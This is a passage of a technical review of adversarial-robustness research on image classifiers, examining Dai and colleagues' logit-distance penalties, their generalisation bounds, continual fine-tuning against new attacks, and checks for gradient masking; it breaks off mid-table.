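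A network that ignores the image and gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. Every prediction in the first four rows is higher, so for these attacks the bound does not guarantee a loss as low as that network's. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the loss under unseen attacks poorly.

The last row has the opposite problem, because both measured losses exceed their upper limits. A correct bound can't be exceeded, so at least one of the searches behind these numbers missed the true maximum. With VR, the loss was 0.85 under the training attack and 1.51 under the larger attack, so the variation under the larger attack must be at least (1.51 − 0.85)/√2, or 0.47. The predicted limit corresponds to a variation of only about 0.22. The search for the furthest pair of logits is the most likely source of the error, and if it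 missed the maximum here, it may have done so elsewhere.

Dai and colleagues describe the slopes as relatively small and suggest that this is because neural networks are piecewise linear. This explanation fits some rows better than others. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the fitted slope is about 16, nearly five times the maximum for a single linear map.

The points also curve away from the straight line. When ℓ∞ is the unseen attack, they lie further below it as the variation grows. In a separate set of 60 networks trained with a weaker StAdv, Dai and colleagues found that two slopes would fit better than one, with the steeper slope near zero. If a single network follows such a curve as λ rises, the penalty must bring the variation under the training attack close to zero before the variation under the unseen attack falls much.

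The slopes also depend on training. Dai and colleagues found shallower slopes with 300 untrained networks when ℓ∞ was the unseen attack. A slope measured on networks trained one way may therefore not hold for networks trained another way.

### The 2025 bound

The 2022 theorem applies only when the unseen attack contains the training attack. Dai and colleagues removed this condition in 2025. Let *d*<sub>S</sub>(*x*) be the largest logit distance between *x* and any perturbation in *S*(*x*), which is the ALR penalty on that picture, and let *d*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) be the same distance for *T*. Assume that the loss is Lipschitz with constant *K* and always lies between 0 and *B*. Then for *n* independently drawn pictures, with probability at least 1 − δ,

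$$|L_T-L_S|\le \frac{K}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_T(x_i)+d_S(x_i)\big)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof has three steps.

1. For each picture, subtract the worst loss under *S* from the worst loss under *T*. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent, bounded numbers can stray from its expected value. This gives the last term, which allows for having only a sample of pictures.
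2. Let *a* and *b* be the perturbations with the worst losses in *T*(*x*) and *S*(*x*). Because the loss is Lipschitz, the two losses differ by at most *K*‖*h*(*a*) − *h*(*b*)‖₂.
3. Go from *h*(*a*) to *h*(*b*) by way of *h*(*x*). By the triangle inequality the distance is at most *d*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) + *d*<sub>S</sub>(*x*). Average this over the sample and add the term from step 1.

For 10,000 pictures, losses between 0 and 1, and 95% confidence, the sampling term is √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.014. The published proof makes a small mistake by using a range of 1 for the difference between two losses. That difference can be anything from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the corrected term is about 0.027.

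A corollary applies the same steps to the gap between the clean loss and the loss under the union of the two attacks. This gap can't be negative, because the attacker can leave the picture unchanged, so the figure of 0.014 is right in this case. The corollary uses the same sum *d*<sub>T</sub> + *d*<sub>S</sub>, although its proof needs only the larger of the two distances for each picture.

### The distance that training never measures

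ALR lowers *d*<sub>S</sub>, but the bound also contains *d*<sub>T</sub>, which the trainer can't measure. When the unseen attack is the more damaging one, the bound doesn't even need *d*<sub>S</sub>. The training attack may leave a picture unchanged, so its loss is at least the clean loss *L*. Therefore

$$L_T-L_S\le L_T-L\le K\,\mathbb{E}[d_T(x)].$$

The quantity that ALR penalises no longer appears. Dai and colleagues infer from their theorem that regularising against one attack should make a network more resilient to unseen ones. That follows only if *d*<sub>T</sub> falls when *d*<sub>S</sub> does. The expansion function was meant to link the two, but the 2025 theorem does not use it.

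An appendix to the 2022 paper contains a tighter bound, which also holds without the containment condition. It replaces the variation with the largest distance between any logits the unseen attack can produce and the nearest logits the training attack can reach. Suppose a network has one logit, which is 8 on the original picture. The training attack can lower it to 5 and the unseen attack to 3, so the distance is 2. If a penalty keeps the training attack from lowering the logit below 7, but the unseen attack can still lower it to 3, the distance grows to 4. The network is no weaker than before, but the gap between its losses under the two attacks has widened.

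There is still a plausible reason for *d*<sub>T</sub> to fall along with *d*<sub>S</sub>. In the picture with a sharp black-and-white edge, moving the edge sideways by a tenth of a pixel is an ℓ2 change of 0.98. If the original is blended gradually into the shifted picture, the first 51% of the blend lies within the training limit of 0.5, where ALR restrains the logits. If the logits move at a steady rate along the whole blend, their total movement is at most about twice *d*<sub>S</sub>, and halving *d*<sub>S</sub> halves this bound. The argument weakens when the unseen change is much larger than the training limit, because only a small part of the blend lies within that limit. It fails if the logits stay flat up to the limit and move sharply beyond it, like the ReLU unit above.

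The theory gives less support to UR and GR, since random noise appears in neither bound. A noise penalty could lower *d*<sub>T</sub> by making the network less sensitive overall, but this also needs to be tested experimentally.

### A small gap can hide a high loss

Both bounds limit only the difference between two losses, so a network can satisfy them even if both losses are high. For example, the difference is zero for a useless network that returns the same logits for every picture.

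A milder version of this appears in the 2022 measurements. For the ℓ∞-trained networks, the loss under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 was within 0.01 of the loss under the training attack, with or without VR. But the ℓ2 loss was higher with VR, at 1.27 compared with 0.93 without it.

Scaling the logits narrows the gap without making the network any more robust. Suppose that on a clean picture the true class has a logit of 8 and the other nine classes have logits of 0. An attack lowers the true class to 0 and raises one wrong class to 8. Now divide every logit that the network produces by ten:

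| | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Gap | Logit distance | Label under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.003 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 11.3 | Wrong |
| Logits divided by ten | 1.62 | 2.42 | 0.80 | 1.13 | Wrong |

Dividing every logit by ten shrinks both the gap and the logit distance tenfold, but no label changes and the attack succeeds exactly as before. The higher clean loss discourages this shrinking, but the larger λ is, the more smaller logits reduce the penalty.

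The logits may have shrunk somewhat in the 2022 networks. With VR, the loss under the training attack rose from 0.64 to 0.85 for ℓ2 and from 0.93 to 1.26 for ℓ∞. Yet in the paper's main results, accuracy under the same attacks rose slightly, from 66.65% to 67.38% for ℓ2 and from 47.47% to 48.84% for ℓ∞. Smaller logits would produce this pattern, but Dai and colleagues don't give the value of λ used for the loss figures, so the losses and accuracies may come from different networks.

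Shrinking could also explain much of the fall in StAdv loss from 12.26 to 2.10 for the ℓ2-trained networks, but it can't explain the rise in StAdv accuracy from 0.76% to 34.40%. So accuracy is much better evidence for VR than the loss gap.

To compare logit distances between networks, a trainer can first divide each network's distance by its typical margin on clean images, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. Scaling the logits multiplies the distance and the margin by the same factor, so their ratio does not change.

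### Choosing a loss and a sample that fit the proof

The 2025 theorem requires a loss that is Lipschitz and bounded. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz but unbounded. Dai and colleagues note this in a footnote and point out that the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, is bounded. But the 0-1 loss isn't Lipschitz, because a tiny change in the logits can move it from 0 to 1 when two classes are almost tied.

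One repair is to keep cross-entropy and use the fact that a fixed network's logits stay within a finite range on pictures whose colour values lie between 0 and 1. If the ten logits never differ by more than 20, cross-entropy never exceeds about 22.2. The sampling term for 10,000 pictures is then 0.60 instead of 0.027, which is large for a loss that is 2.30 under uniform guessing.

The ramp loss is a better choice. Let the margin be the true class's logit minus the highest of the others. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, 0 when it is at least 1, and 1 minus the margin in between. It is bounded by 1 and Lipschitz with *K* = √2, and it is never lower than the 0-1 loss. So, with 95% confidence,

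$$\text{error rate under } T\ \le\ \text{clean ramp loss}+\frac{\sqrt2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n d_T(x_i)+0.014.$$

Here *n* is 10,000 and the clean ramp loss is averaged over all pictures, not only the sample. The bound is useful only while the average *d*<sub>T</sub> stays below about 0.7, because beyond that the right-hand side exceeds 1. The ramp loss also penalises shrinking the logits. In the example above, dividing the logits by ten reduces the clean margin from 8 to 0.8 and raises the clean ramp loss from 0 to 0.2.

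Hoeffding's inequality also requires pictures that had no influence on the network. The training pictures don't qualify, because training adjusted the weights to lower the loss and the penalty on them. The bound therefore can't use the average ALR penalty from training, and the distances need measuring again on held-out pictures.

Test pictures qualify only if nobody used them to choose the network, but in 2022 Dai and colleagues reported each network at the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. This is easy to correct for by requiring the inequality to hold for all candidate epochs at once. With 200 epochs, that would raise the sampling term from 0.014 to 0.021. The unknown *d*<sub>T</sub> is a far bigger problem than either of these technicalities.

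### Logit distance and loss during fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested the 2025 corollary on a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks. They fine-tuned it for 25 epochs to resist StAdv as well, using either no penalty, UR or ALR. Throughout, they recorded the sum of the logit distances under the two attacks and the gap between the clean loss and the union loss.

The gap and the distance rose together in all three runs, and both were considerably lower with either penalty. Dai and colleagues call the correlation visible but give no coefficient. The individual losses are more persuasive than the correlation. The clean loss fell during fine-tuning with or without a penalty, but the union loss rose without a penalty and fell with one, so the narrower gap didn't come simply from a worse clean loss.

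This supports using a penalty in fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence about unseen attacks, because the fine-tuning used both ℓ2 and StAdv. Scaling could also explain the correlation. If the logits grow during fine-tuning, the distance and the gap tend to grow with them, whether or not the network becomes easier to fool.

The theorem also does not directly explain why a penalty might preserve robustness to an earlier attack. It compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a change between the network before and after fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues list this among the gaps in their theory. A more direct test of the claim about unseen attacks would leave StAdv out of both stages of training, measure *d*<sub>T</sub> for it at several values of λ, and divide each distance by the network's clean margin.

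## Regularising while fine-tuning on a new attack

Fine-tuning must quickly make the model robust to a new attack while preserving its robustness to earlier ones. A penalty can help, but much of its apparent benefit during fine-tuning comes from initial training. Random noise can improve initial training but mostly does harm in fine-tuning.

Dai and Xiang (2024) argued in *Position* that a defence should include a way to adapt the model quickly to new attacks. They called one version of this problem continual adaptive robustness.

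### Two loss tolerances and a grace period

Let *K*(*t*) be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time *t*, and *h*ₜ the model in use. The defender measures its union loss, in which the attacker uses whichever known attack does the most damage to each picture:

$$L(h_t,t)=\mathbb{E}\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h_t(P(x)),y\big)$$

Here *P*(*x*) is the adversarial example that attack *P* makes from picture *x*. The defender also chooses a grace period Δt and two tolerances, δ_known and the larger δ_unknown. A defence achieves continual adaptive robustness if, at every time *t* after deployment,

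- *L* is at most δ_unknown whenever the defender discovered an attack less than Δt ago;
- *L* is at most δ_known at all other times.

Suppose a team measures loss as the error rate and chooses a δ_known of 50%, a δ_unknown of 70% and a grace period of one day. When StAdv appears, the model must already have a union accuracy of at least 30% over ℓ2 and StAdv, and a day later it must reach 50%. An ordinary ℓ2-trained model with 2.08% accuracy under StAdv misses the 30% threshold. A model trained with ALR in the same experiment meets it, because its union accuracy is 31.27% over four attacks that include these two.

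The definition leaves out some difficulties. The grace period starts when the defender discovers the attack, which may be long after an attacker first used it. If new attacks arrive more often than once per grace period, the stricter tolerance never applies. δ_known also stays fixed while *K*(*t*) grows, so a defence that meets it for two attacks may fail to meet it for four.

### Which attack to train on

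Dai and colleagues start from an adversarially trained model and fine-tune it each time they add an attack to the known set. They compare three ways of choosing the attack for each batch of training images.

**Newest attack only.** The trainer uses the new attack for every batch and ignores the others. This shows how much the model forgets.

The worst-case method runs every known attack on each image and trains on the result with the highest loss. Training takes longer with each new attack. On CIFAR-10, ten epochs took 4.00 hours with two known attacks and 8.45 hours with four.

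**Sampling by error rate.** The trainer picks one attack per batch, more often if the model does badly against it. The probability of picking attack *P* is

$$p(P)=\frac{\text{err}(P)}{\sum_{Q\in K(t)}\text{err}(Q)},$$

where err(*P*) is a running average of the loss under *P*. If that average is 2.4 for StAdv and 0.8 for ℓ2, StAdv gets three batches in four. If StAdv's average later falls to 0.8, the two attacks get equal shares. An update took about 2.3 hours however many attacks were known.

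Croce and Hein introduced the sampling method in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (2021). They found that fine-tuning a model already robust to one ℓp attack for three epochs on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, could make it robust to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. Dai and colleagues extended the method to attacks such as StAdv and ReColor.

Worst-case training and sampling both use replay, which means they keep training on earlier attacks. A team that still has its training images and the code for each attack can generate new adversarial examples, so it doesn't need an archive of old ones.

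The ALR penalty uses the same attack as the batch. When training uses only StAdv, ALR therefore limits how far StAdv moves the logits, and the loss doesn't include ℓ2 attacks.

### From ℓ2 to StAdv on CIFAR-10

The main experiment starts with ℓ2 and adds StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor in that order. Some models use no penalty at any stage, while others use ALR throughout, with λ = 1 in initial training and λ = 0.5 in fine-tuning. These are the accuracies before and after the StAdv update, when ℓ∞ and ReColor are still unseen:

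| | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, no penalty | 91.17% | 69.70% | 2.08% | 28.41% | 44.94% |
| Before, ALR | 89.43% | 69.84% | 48.23% | 34.00% | 65.46% |
| StAdv only | 80.89% | 45.45% | 54.50% | 6.09% | 41.98% |
| StAdv only, ALR | 87.24% | 62.22% | 61.50% | 21.40% | 70.87% |
| Sampling | 84.70% | 57.88% | 54.27% | 14.38% | 51.08% |
| Sampling, ALR | 86.03% | 59.18% | 65.14% | 15.36% | 63.31% |
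| Worst case | 83.73% | 57.07% | 58.67% | 12.51% | 49.03% |

Fine-tuning on StAdv alone lowered the plain model's ℓ2 accuracy by 24.25 points and the ALR model's by only 7.62. Fine-tuning may have had to change the ALR model less, since its accuracy under StAdv was already 48.23%. The penalty during fine-tuning may also have helped. These runs can't separate the two causes, because the ALR models had the penalty at both stages.

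The best ReColor accuracy was 70.87% with ALR and 51.08% without it, a difference of about 20 points. The difference was already 20.52 points before fine-tuning began, so the result is good evidence for using ALR in initial training but little evidence of what it adds during fine-tuning.

Accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell with every method. For the model that used ALR with StAdv alone, union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 31.27% to 21.14%. The update protected the model against StAdv but left it more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, which it had not yet encountered.

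Small differences in the table deserve little weight because accuracy also depends on training length. When Dai and colleagues ran sampling with ALR for 25 epochs instead of ten, ReColor and ℓ∞ accuracy rose by seven to nine points and StAdv accuracy fell by six.

### Forgetting over three updates

Union accuracy over the attacks known at each point shows how well each method holds up as the sequence continues:

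| Fine-tuning | After StAdv | After ℓ∞ | After ReColor | Hours for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 7.5 |
| Newest only, ALR | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 10.7 |
| Sampling | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 7.0 |
| Sampling, ALR | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 9.7 |
| Worst case | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 18.1 |

ALR slows forgetting but isn't a substitute for replay. When the trainer used only the newest attack, StAdv accuracy fell from 54.50% to 3.93% over the last two updates. With ALR it fell from 61.50% to 25.77%, and with both ALR and sampling it fell from 65.14% to 58.50%.

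Worst-case fine-tuning without a penalty scored about a point higher than sampling with ALR, but it took nearly twice as long and had lower clean accuracy (83.64% against 87.62%). Dai and colleagues list no run that combines worst-case fine-tuning with ALR, which would be the natural next experiment if time allows.

### Some updates are not worth making

The model with sampling and ALR did not benefit overall from its ReColor update. After 3.35 more hours of training, its accuracy under ReColor rose from 72.16% to 72.35%, but its union accuracy over all four attacks fell from 35.52% to 34.92%.

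Dai and colleagues also ran a second sequence, which gives a stronger example. It starts with ℓ∞ and adds StAdv, ReColor and ℓ2. With sampling and ALR, union accuracy over all four attacks changed as follows:

| | After StAdv | After ReColor | After ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 40.69% | 38.24% |
| ImageNette | 55.62% | 52.94% | 51.95% |

On both datasets, the model performed best before training on ReColor or ℓ2. With worst-case fine-tuning, by contrast, union accuracy rose slightly between the StAdv update and the last one, from 40.96% to 41.48% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.66% to 54.19% on ImageNette.

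A plausible reason is that sampling gives some batches to every known attack, even those that rarely determine union accuracy. ReColor and ℓ2 were the easier attacks here, so training on them left fewer batches for StAdv and ℓ∞. Worst-case training instead uses the most damaging attack for each image.

### A penalty in one stage at a time

To separate the stages, Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on ImageNette with each of the twelve attacks, then fine-tuned each model on each of the twelve, giving 144 pairs of attacks. When both attacks in a pair were of the same type, the new one was meant to have a larger limit. However, the larger ℓ2 limit they give is 1, which is already their usual limit for ImageNette, so the ℓ2 pair may contain no new attack. All runs used sampling by error rate.

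One set of runs used a penalty in initial training but not in fine-tuning. For most attack pairs, this raised accuracy on both attacks and on their union. ALR and VR improved results more consistently than UR and GR. A likely reason is that the regularised models started fine-tuning with higher accuracy on the new attack.

The ALR and VR penalties mostly maintained clean accuracy after fine-tuning, although ALR lowered it when the initial attack was StAdv. UR raised it for several initial attacks, including Elastic, Wood and Pixel. GR either left it unchanged or lowered it.

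The other set started from models without a penalty and added one only during fine-tuning. ALR raised union accuracy for most pairs of initial and new attacks, with some of the largest gains from StAdv to Kaleidoscope (8.66 points) and from ℓ2 to Snow (7.85 points). It also lowered clean accuracy. Its effect on accuracy against the initial attack was mixed, but that accuracy generally fell when the new attack was ℓ∞.

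VR also helped in some pairs, though much less consistently than ALR. UR and GR generally lowered accuracy on the initial attack, the new attack and their union.

### Does regularised fine-tuning help against attacks still unseen?

The 144 pairs don't test this, because the union in each pair covers only the two attacks the model was trained on. The sequences provide some evidence, since two attacks are still unseen after the StAdv update. But the models with ALR in fine-tuning also had it in initial training.

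One way to allow for this is to check whether the ALR model's lead over the plain model grows during fine-tuning. The table gives that lead in percentage points before and after the StAdv update, with sampling in both cases. A negative number means the plain model was ahead.

| Dataset and initial attack | Lead on ReColor | Lead on the other unseen attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20.5 → 12.2 | ℓ∞: 5.6 → 1.0 |
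| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 5.5 → 4.6 | ℓ∞: 17.6 → 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 0.9 → −0.7 | ℓ∞: 5.5 → 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 6.2 → 7.6 | ℓ2: −1.3 → −0.9 |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 1.9 → 3.5 | ℓ2: −5.7 → −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | −2.2 → −1.1 | ℓ2: −1.7 → −2.1 |

(For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, the published ReColor accuracy before fine-tuning repeats the ℓ2 figure. The 6.2 here uses 68.66%, the value implied by the published average.)

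The lead shrank in all six cases that began with ℓ2 and grew slightly in five of the six that began with ℓ∞, so there is no consistent sign that ALR in fine-tuning adds protection against unseen attacks. A direct test would fine-tune the same model with and without ALR, then measure both versions on attacks absent from training. The 144 pairs of models would suit this test because each model was trained on at most two of the twelve attacks.

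### Why noise does harm at this stage

Dai and colleagues observe that UR and GR lowered accuracy on the training attack during initial training. They infer that noise penalties generally reduce accuracy on the attacks used in training, which in fine-tuning include the attacks that matter most.

This explanation fits GR better than UR. The observation behind it comes from CIFAR-10 with UR at λ = 5, while the fine-tuning runs used ImageNette and apparently λ = 1. In initial training on ImageNette at λ = 1, UR raised accuracy on the training attack for five of the twelve attacks and lowered it for seven, with an average gain of 0.2 points. GR, at the strength used in fine-tuning, lowered it for ten of the twelve, with an average loss of 3.2 points across all twelve. Something else must therefore explain why UR was harmful in fine-tuning.

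Introducing the noise penalty abruptly may be part of the problem. The initial models were trained without one, and fine-tuning lasts only ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate in initial training. Much of that short run could go into making the logits stable under noise, leaving less for learning the new attack. If so, the harm should be smaller with a lower λ, or with a model trained with UR from the start. Dai and colleagues' comparisons do not test either possibility.

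UR also isn't always harmful, since it lowered the union loss in the earlier CIFAR-10 run from ℓ2 to StAdv. Still, a team has little reason to choose noise for fine-tuning when ALR does better and takes only slightly more compute.

### Where ALR fails

The clearest failure occurs on CIFAR-100 when the trainer fine-tunes an ℓ∞ model on StAdv alone. With ALR, ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 28.01% to 3.81%, compared with a fall from 27.61% to 15.43% without it. However, the ALR model reached higher accuracy on StAdv, at 35.21% against 24.29%.

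The penalty covered only StAdv, so it could favour a network that was stable under shifted pixels but vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. A faulty run is unlikely to be the cause, because training for 25 epochs left ℓ∞ accuracy even lower, at 2.60%. Replay sampling removed the problem, and ℓ∞ accuracy after the StAdv update was then 23.33% with ALR and 22.75% without it.

Replay did not prevent a different failure in the sequence that begins with ℓ2. With sampling, the ALR model had higher union accuracy than the plain model after the first two updates (23.62% against 21.02%, then 12.59% against 10.46%), but lower accuracy after the ReColor update (8.11% against 10.57%). Most of the shortfall was on StAdv, where the ALR model scored 10.89% and the plain model 19.78%.

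Dai and colleagues suggest that ALR gains little on CIFAR-100 because robustness to several attacks is hard to achieve there. Worst-case fine-tuning reached 14.55% in the same sequence, so there was room to improve, and this difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

### Fine-tuning or starting again

A team could instead train a new model on every known attack. The table compares union accuracy over all four attacks at the end of each sequence. "From scratch" means worst-case training on all four for up to 100 epochs, without a penalty.

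| Dataset and initial attack | Sampling | Sampling, ALR | Worst-case fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 29.44% | 34.92% | 36.02% | 37.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 37.23% | 38.24% | 41.48% | 37.44% |
| ImageNette, ℓ2 | 36.31% | 42.62% | 41.40% | 55.31% |
| ImageNette, ℓ∞ | 50.55% | 51.95% | 54.19% | 55.31% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 10.57% | 8.11% | 14.55% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 15.83% | 15.96% | 18.61% | 19.15% |

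ALR improved on plain sampling in five of the six sequences, but worst-case fine-tuning beat both in five of the six. Starting with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 raised the result of plain sampling by 5 to 14 points, which on each dataset was more than ALR added in either sequence. Dai and colleagues leave open which attack to start with, and these results suggest this choice deserves at least as much attention as the penalty.

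On CIFAR-10, training from scratch took 61 hours. The ℓ2-first sequence with sampling and ALR took 27 hours including initial training, or 21 if the lower of the two published initial training times is right. Worst-case fine-tuning without a penalty also took 27 hours in total and reached a higher union accuracy. Sampling attacks at random while training from scratch took only 13 hours, but its union accuracy was 30.76%.

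During the grace period, the time needed for the latest update matters more than these totals. The update that added ReColor took 3.35 hours using sampling with ALR, against 8.45 hours using worst-case fine-tuning. Training from scratch would take days. The wait might be worth it on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 when the initial attack was ℓ2, because fine-tuning with ALR ended more than ten points behind training from scratch in those cases.

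### Other continual defences

ALR doesn't directly penalise changes between the old network and the new one, but some related defences do.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training*, penalise the difference between the previous model's predictions and the current model's. They also replay up to 1,000 stored examples. To choose these, they alter each picture in several ways, such as by changing its colours, and rank the pictures by how often the model's prediction changes. They then take examples at regular intervals along this ranking.

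On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' method reached 78.35% accuracy against PGD and 81.92% on clean pictures, compared with 72.49% and 60.52% for plain continual training. These figures aren't comparable with those of Dai and colleagues, because the attacks all used an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and differed only in how they searched for a perturbation. The tests were also black-box, so the attacker could not use the defended model's gradients. When Wang and colleagues quadrupled the limit to 32/255, accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack fell only from 78.4% to 76.7%, so the test attacks were probably weak.

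Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, avoid storing old examples. They alter examples of the new attack to stand in for examples of earlier attacks, and train the model to keep its outputs consistent on the altered examples. This would suit a team that no longer has the code for an earlier attack more than one that can still run every attack.

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) changes the network itself, using several specialised components, called experts, and routers that determine how to combine them. Separate components could reduce forgetting, because training on a new attack need not overwrite everything the model learned for an old one. The paper claims the best results to date on several attack sequences, including on CIFAR-10.

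### What to do when a new attack appears

The evidence supports the following procedure for a team with a deployed model. The λ and the number of epochs come from Dai and colleagues, and another dataset may need different values.

1. Run the new attack on the deployed model, and measure union accuracy over all known attacks on held-out pictures. If it meets the normal tolerance, keep the model and stop here.
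2. Otherwise, fine-tune a copy for ten epochs, using sampling by error rate and ALR with λ = 0.5. Run the same fine-tuning with λ = 0 alongside it, because on CIFAR-100 the penalty sometimes made things worse. Don't train on the new attack alone, and don't add UR or GR.
3. If the grace period allows, also run worst-case fine-tuning. It had the highest union accuracy of the three replay methods in five of the six sequences, though it takes longer with every known attack.
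4. Compare all the candidates with the deployed model on clean accuracy, accuracy under each known attack, and union accuracy. Include at least one attack that none of them trained on, since an update can leave the model more exposed to attacks the team hasn't met.
5. Deploy the candidate with the highest union accuracy among those with acceptable clean accuracy. If none improves on the deployed model, keep that one.
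6. If the chosen model still misses the normal tolerance, start worst-case training from scratch on all known attacks and use the chosen model in the meantime.

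## Checking that a measured gain is real

Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack. When an attack fails to fool the model on a picture, the tester counts that picture as correct, even if a better search would have found an adversarial example. A penalty can therefore raise measured accuracy either by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder to find. Only removing them protects the model, because an attacker can search harder than the tester did.

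### Gradient masking

Under gradient masking, gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose an attack may move a picture up to a distance of 1 in one direction. The true class leads by 2 for the first 0.8 of that distance, and then its lead falls steadily to −1. An attack that starts at the original picture has a gradient of zero, so it never moves. An attack that starts at a random point lands on the slope one time in five and then follows it to the end, where the model misclassifies the picture. Ten random starts succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. In 3,072 dimensions the slope can occupy a far smaller share of the allowed region, so even many restarts may miss it. A bumpy loss can also make attacks fail, because the search stops at a small local peak.

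In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

A robustness gain from a penalty on logit differences is suspect because training lowers nearly the same quantity that an attack tries to raise. The search for ALR and an ordinary PGD attack both start near the original image and follow gradients of the network's outputs. The network can lower the penalty by keeping its logits steady throughout the allowed region, as intended, or only at the points the search reaches. An attack that searches in the same way will fail in either case.

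### What happened to logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed three penalties of this kind in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Besides adversarial logit pairing, they tried clean logit pairing, which pulls together the logits of randomly chosen pairs of unattacked pictures, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under a PGD attack from a previous best of 1.5% to 27.9%.

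Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) retested the defence in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They kept the original rules, under which the attacker must make the network give each picture a chosen wrong label, but ran the attack for many more steps, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. Their plots showed that the loss around some pictures was bumpier than in an ordinary network, which helps explain why a short attack had got stuck.

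In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested all three penalties with better attack settings and many random restarts. The two methods that need less computation offered almost no protection on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Penalty | Dataset | Accuracy under the weaker attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
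| Adversarial logit pairing | ImageNet | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| Clean logit pairing | MNIST | about 62% | about 4% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST | about 71% | about 5% |

Adversarial logit pairing did better in their tests, especially when combined with adversarial training, but it helped much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed.

UR resembles the two methods that failed on MNIST, which used noisy training pictures and no adversarial examples, but the 2025 models with UR also train on a ten-step attack at every update. If the penalty only made adversarial examples harder for short searches to find, the ten-step attack would often still find them and the training loss would rise. This check applies only to the attack used in training. An ℓ2-trained model is not trained on StAdv attacks, so training would not reveal whether its StAdv examples had merely become harder to find.

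ALR is closer to its predecessor, adversarial logit pairing, which also used multi-step attacks. But Kannan and colleagues trained partly on clean images and aimed their training attacks at chosen labels, which makes them easier to resist. The ALR models train only on attacked images, using attacks that may cause any error.

Penalising differences between outputs doesn't always cause masking. TRADES also uses such a penalty, and in the 2022 experiments a ResNet-18 trained with it scored 49.15% under strong ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 47.47% for ordinary adversarial training.

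### Could a one-step penalty be fooled?

Adversarial training can fail when its attack takes only one step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that a single step can work if it starts from a random point. In six minutes, they trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept about 45% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. But sometimes accuracy under multi-step PGD suddenly dropped to almost zero during training, while the network still resisted the one-step attack. They called this catastrophic overfitting.

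Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. They traced the collapse to strong curvature of the loss near the training pictures. The gradient at a picture no longer points the same way as the gradient nearby, so one long step along it misses the damaging perturbations. They add a penalty, GradAlign, that realigns the two gradients.

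The 2025 recipe shortens only the search for ALR or VR, so accuracy on the training attack is unlikely to collapse. The main results show no such collapse. Dai and colleagues measured the ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks as 51.49% with ALR and 51.44% without it. Even the 2022 model that used a single step for both the main ℓ2 attack and VR kept 67.00% accuracy on its training attack.

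The penalty could still fail by itself. The network's logits might become curved in such a way that a one-step search finds little change in them where a ten-step search would find a lot. The measured penalty would then be small, and raising λ would do little to make the logits more stable. The same curvature could also weaken an attack that uses few steps at test time.

A trainer can check for this by computing ALR on the same pictures with one step and with fifty, every few epochs. A sudden rise in the ratio between the two values is cause for concern. The values will differ even in a healthy network, and a ratio near six, as with the linear logit, is not a problem.

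### How Dai and colleagues tested their models

In 2022, Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to test robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A picture counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. APGD-CE is a version of PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, and APGD-T targets one wrong class after another. FAB-T searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Square uses no gradients, so a flat or misleading gradient can't stop it. It changes random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

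They also showed how accuracy fell as each attack joined the test. These are the results for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 with VR at λ = 1:

| Attacks used | ℓ2, limit 0.5 | ℓ2, limit 1 | ℓ∞, limit 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 68.00% | 44.16% | 18.23% |
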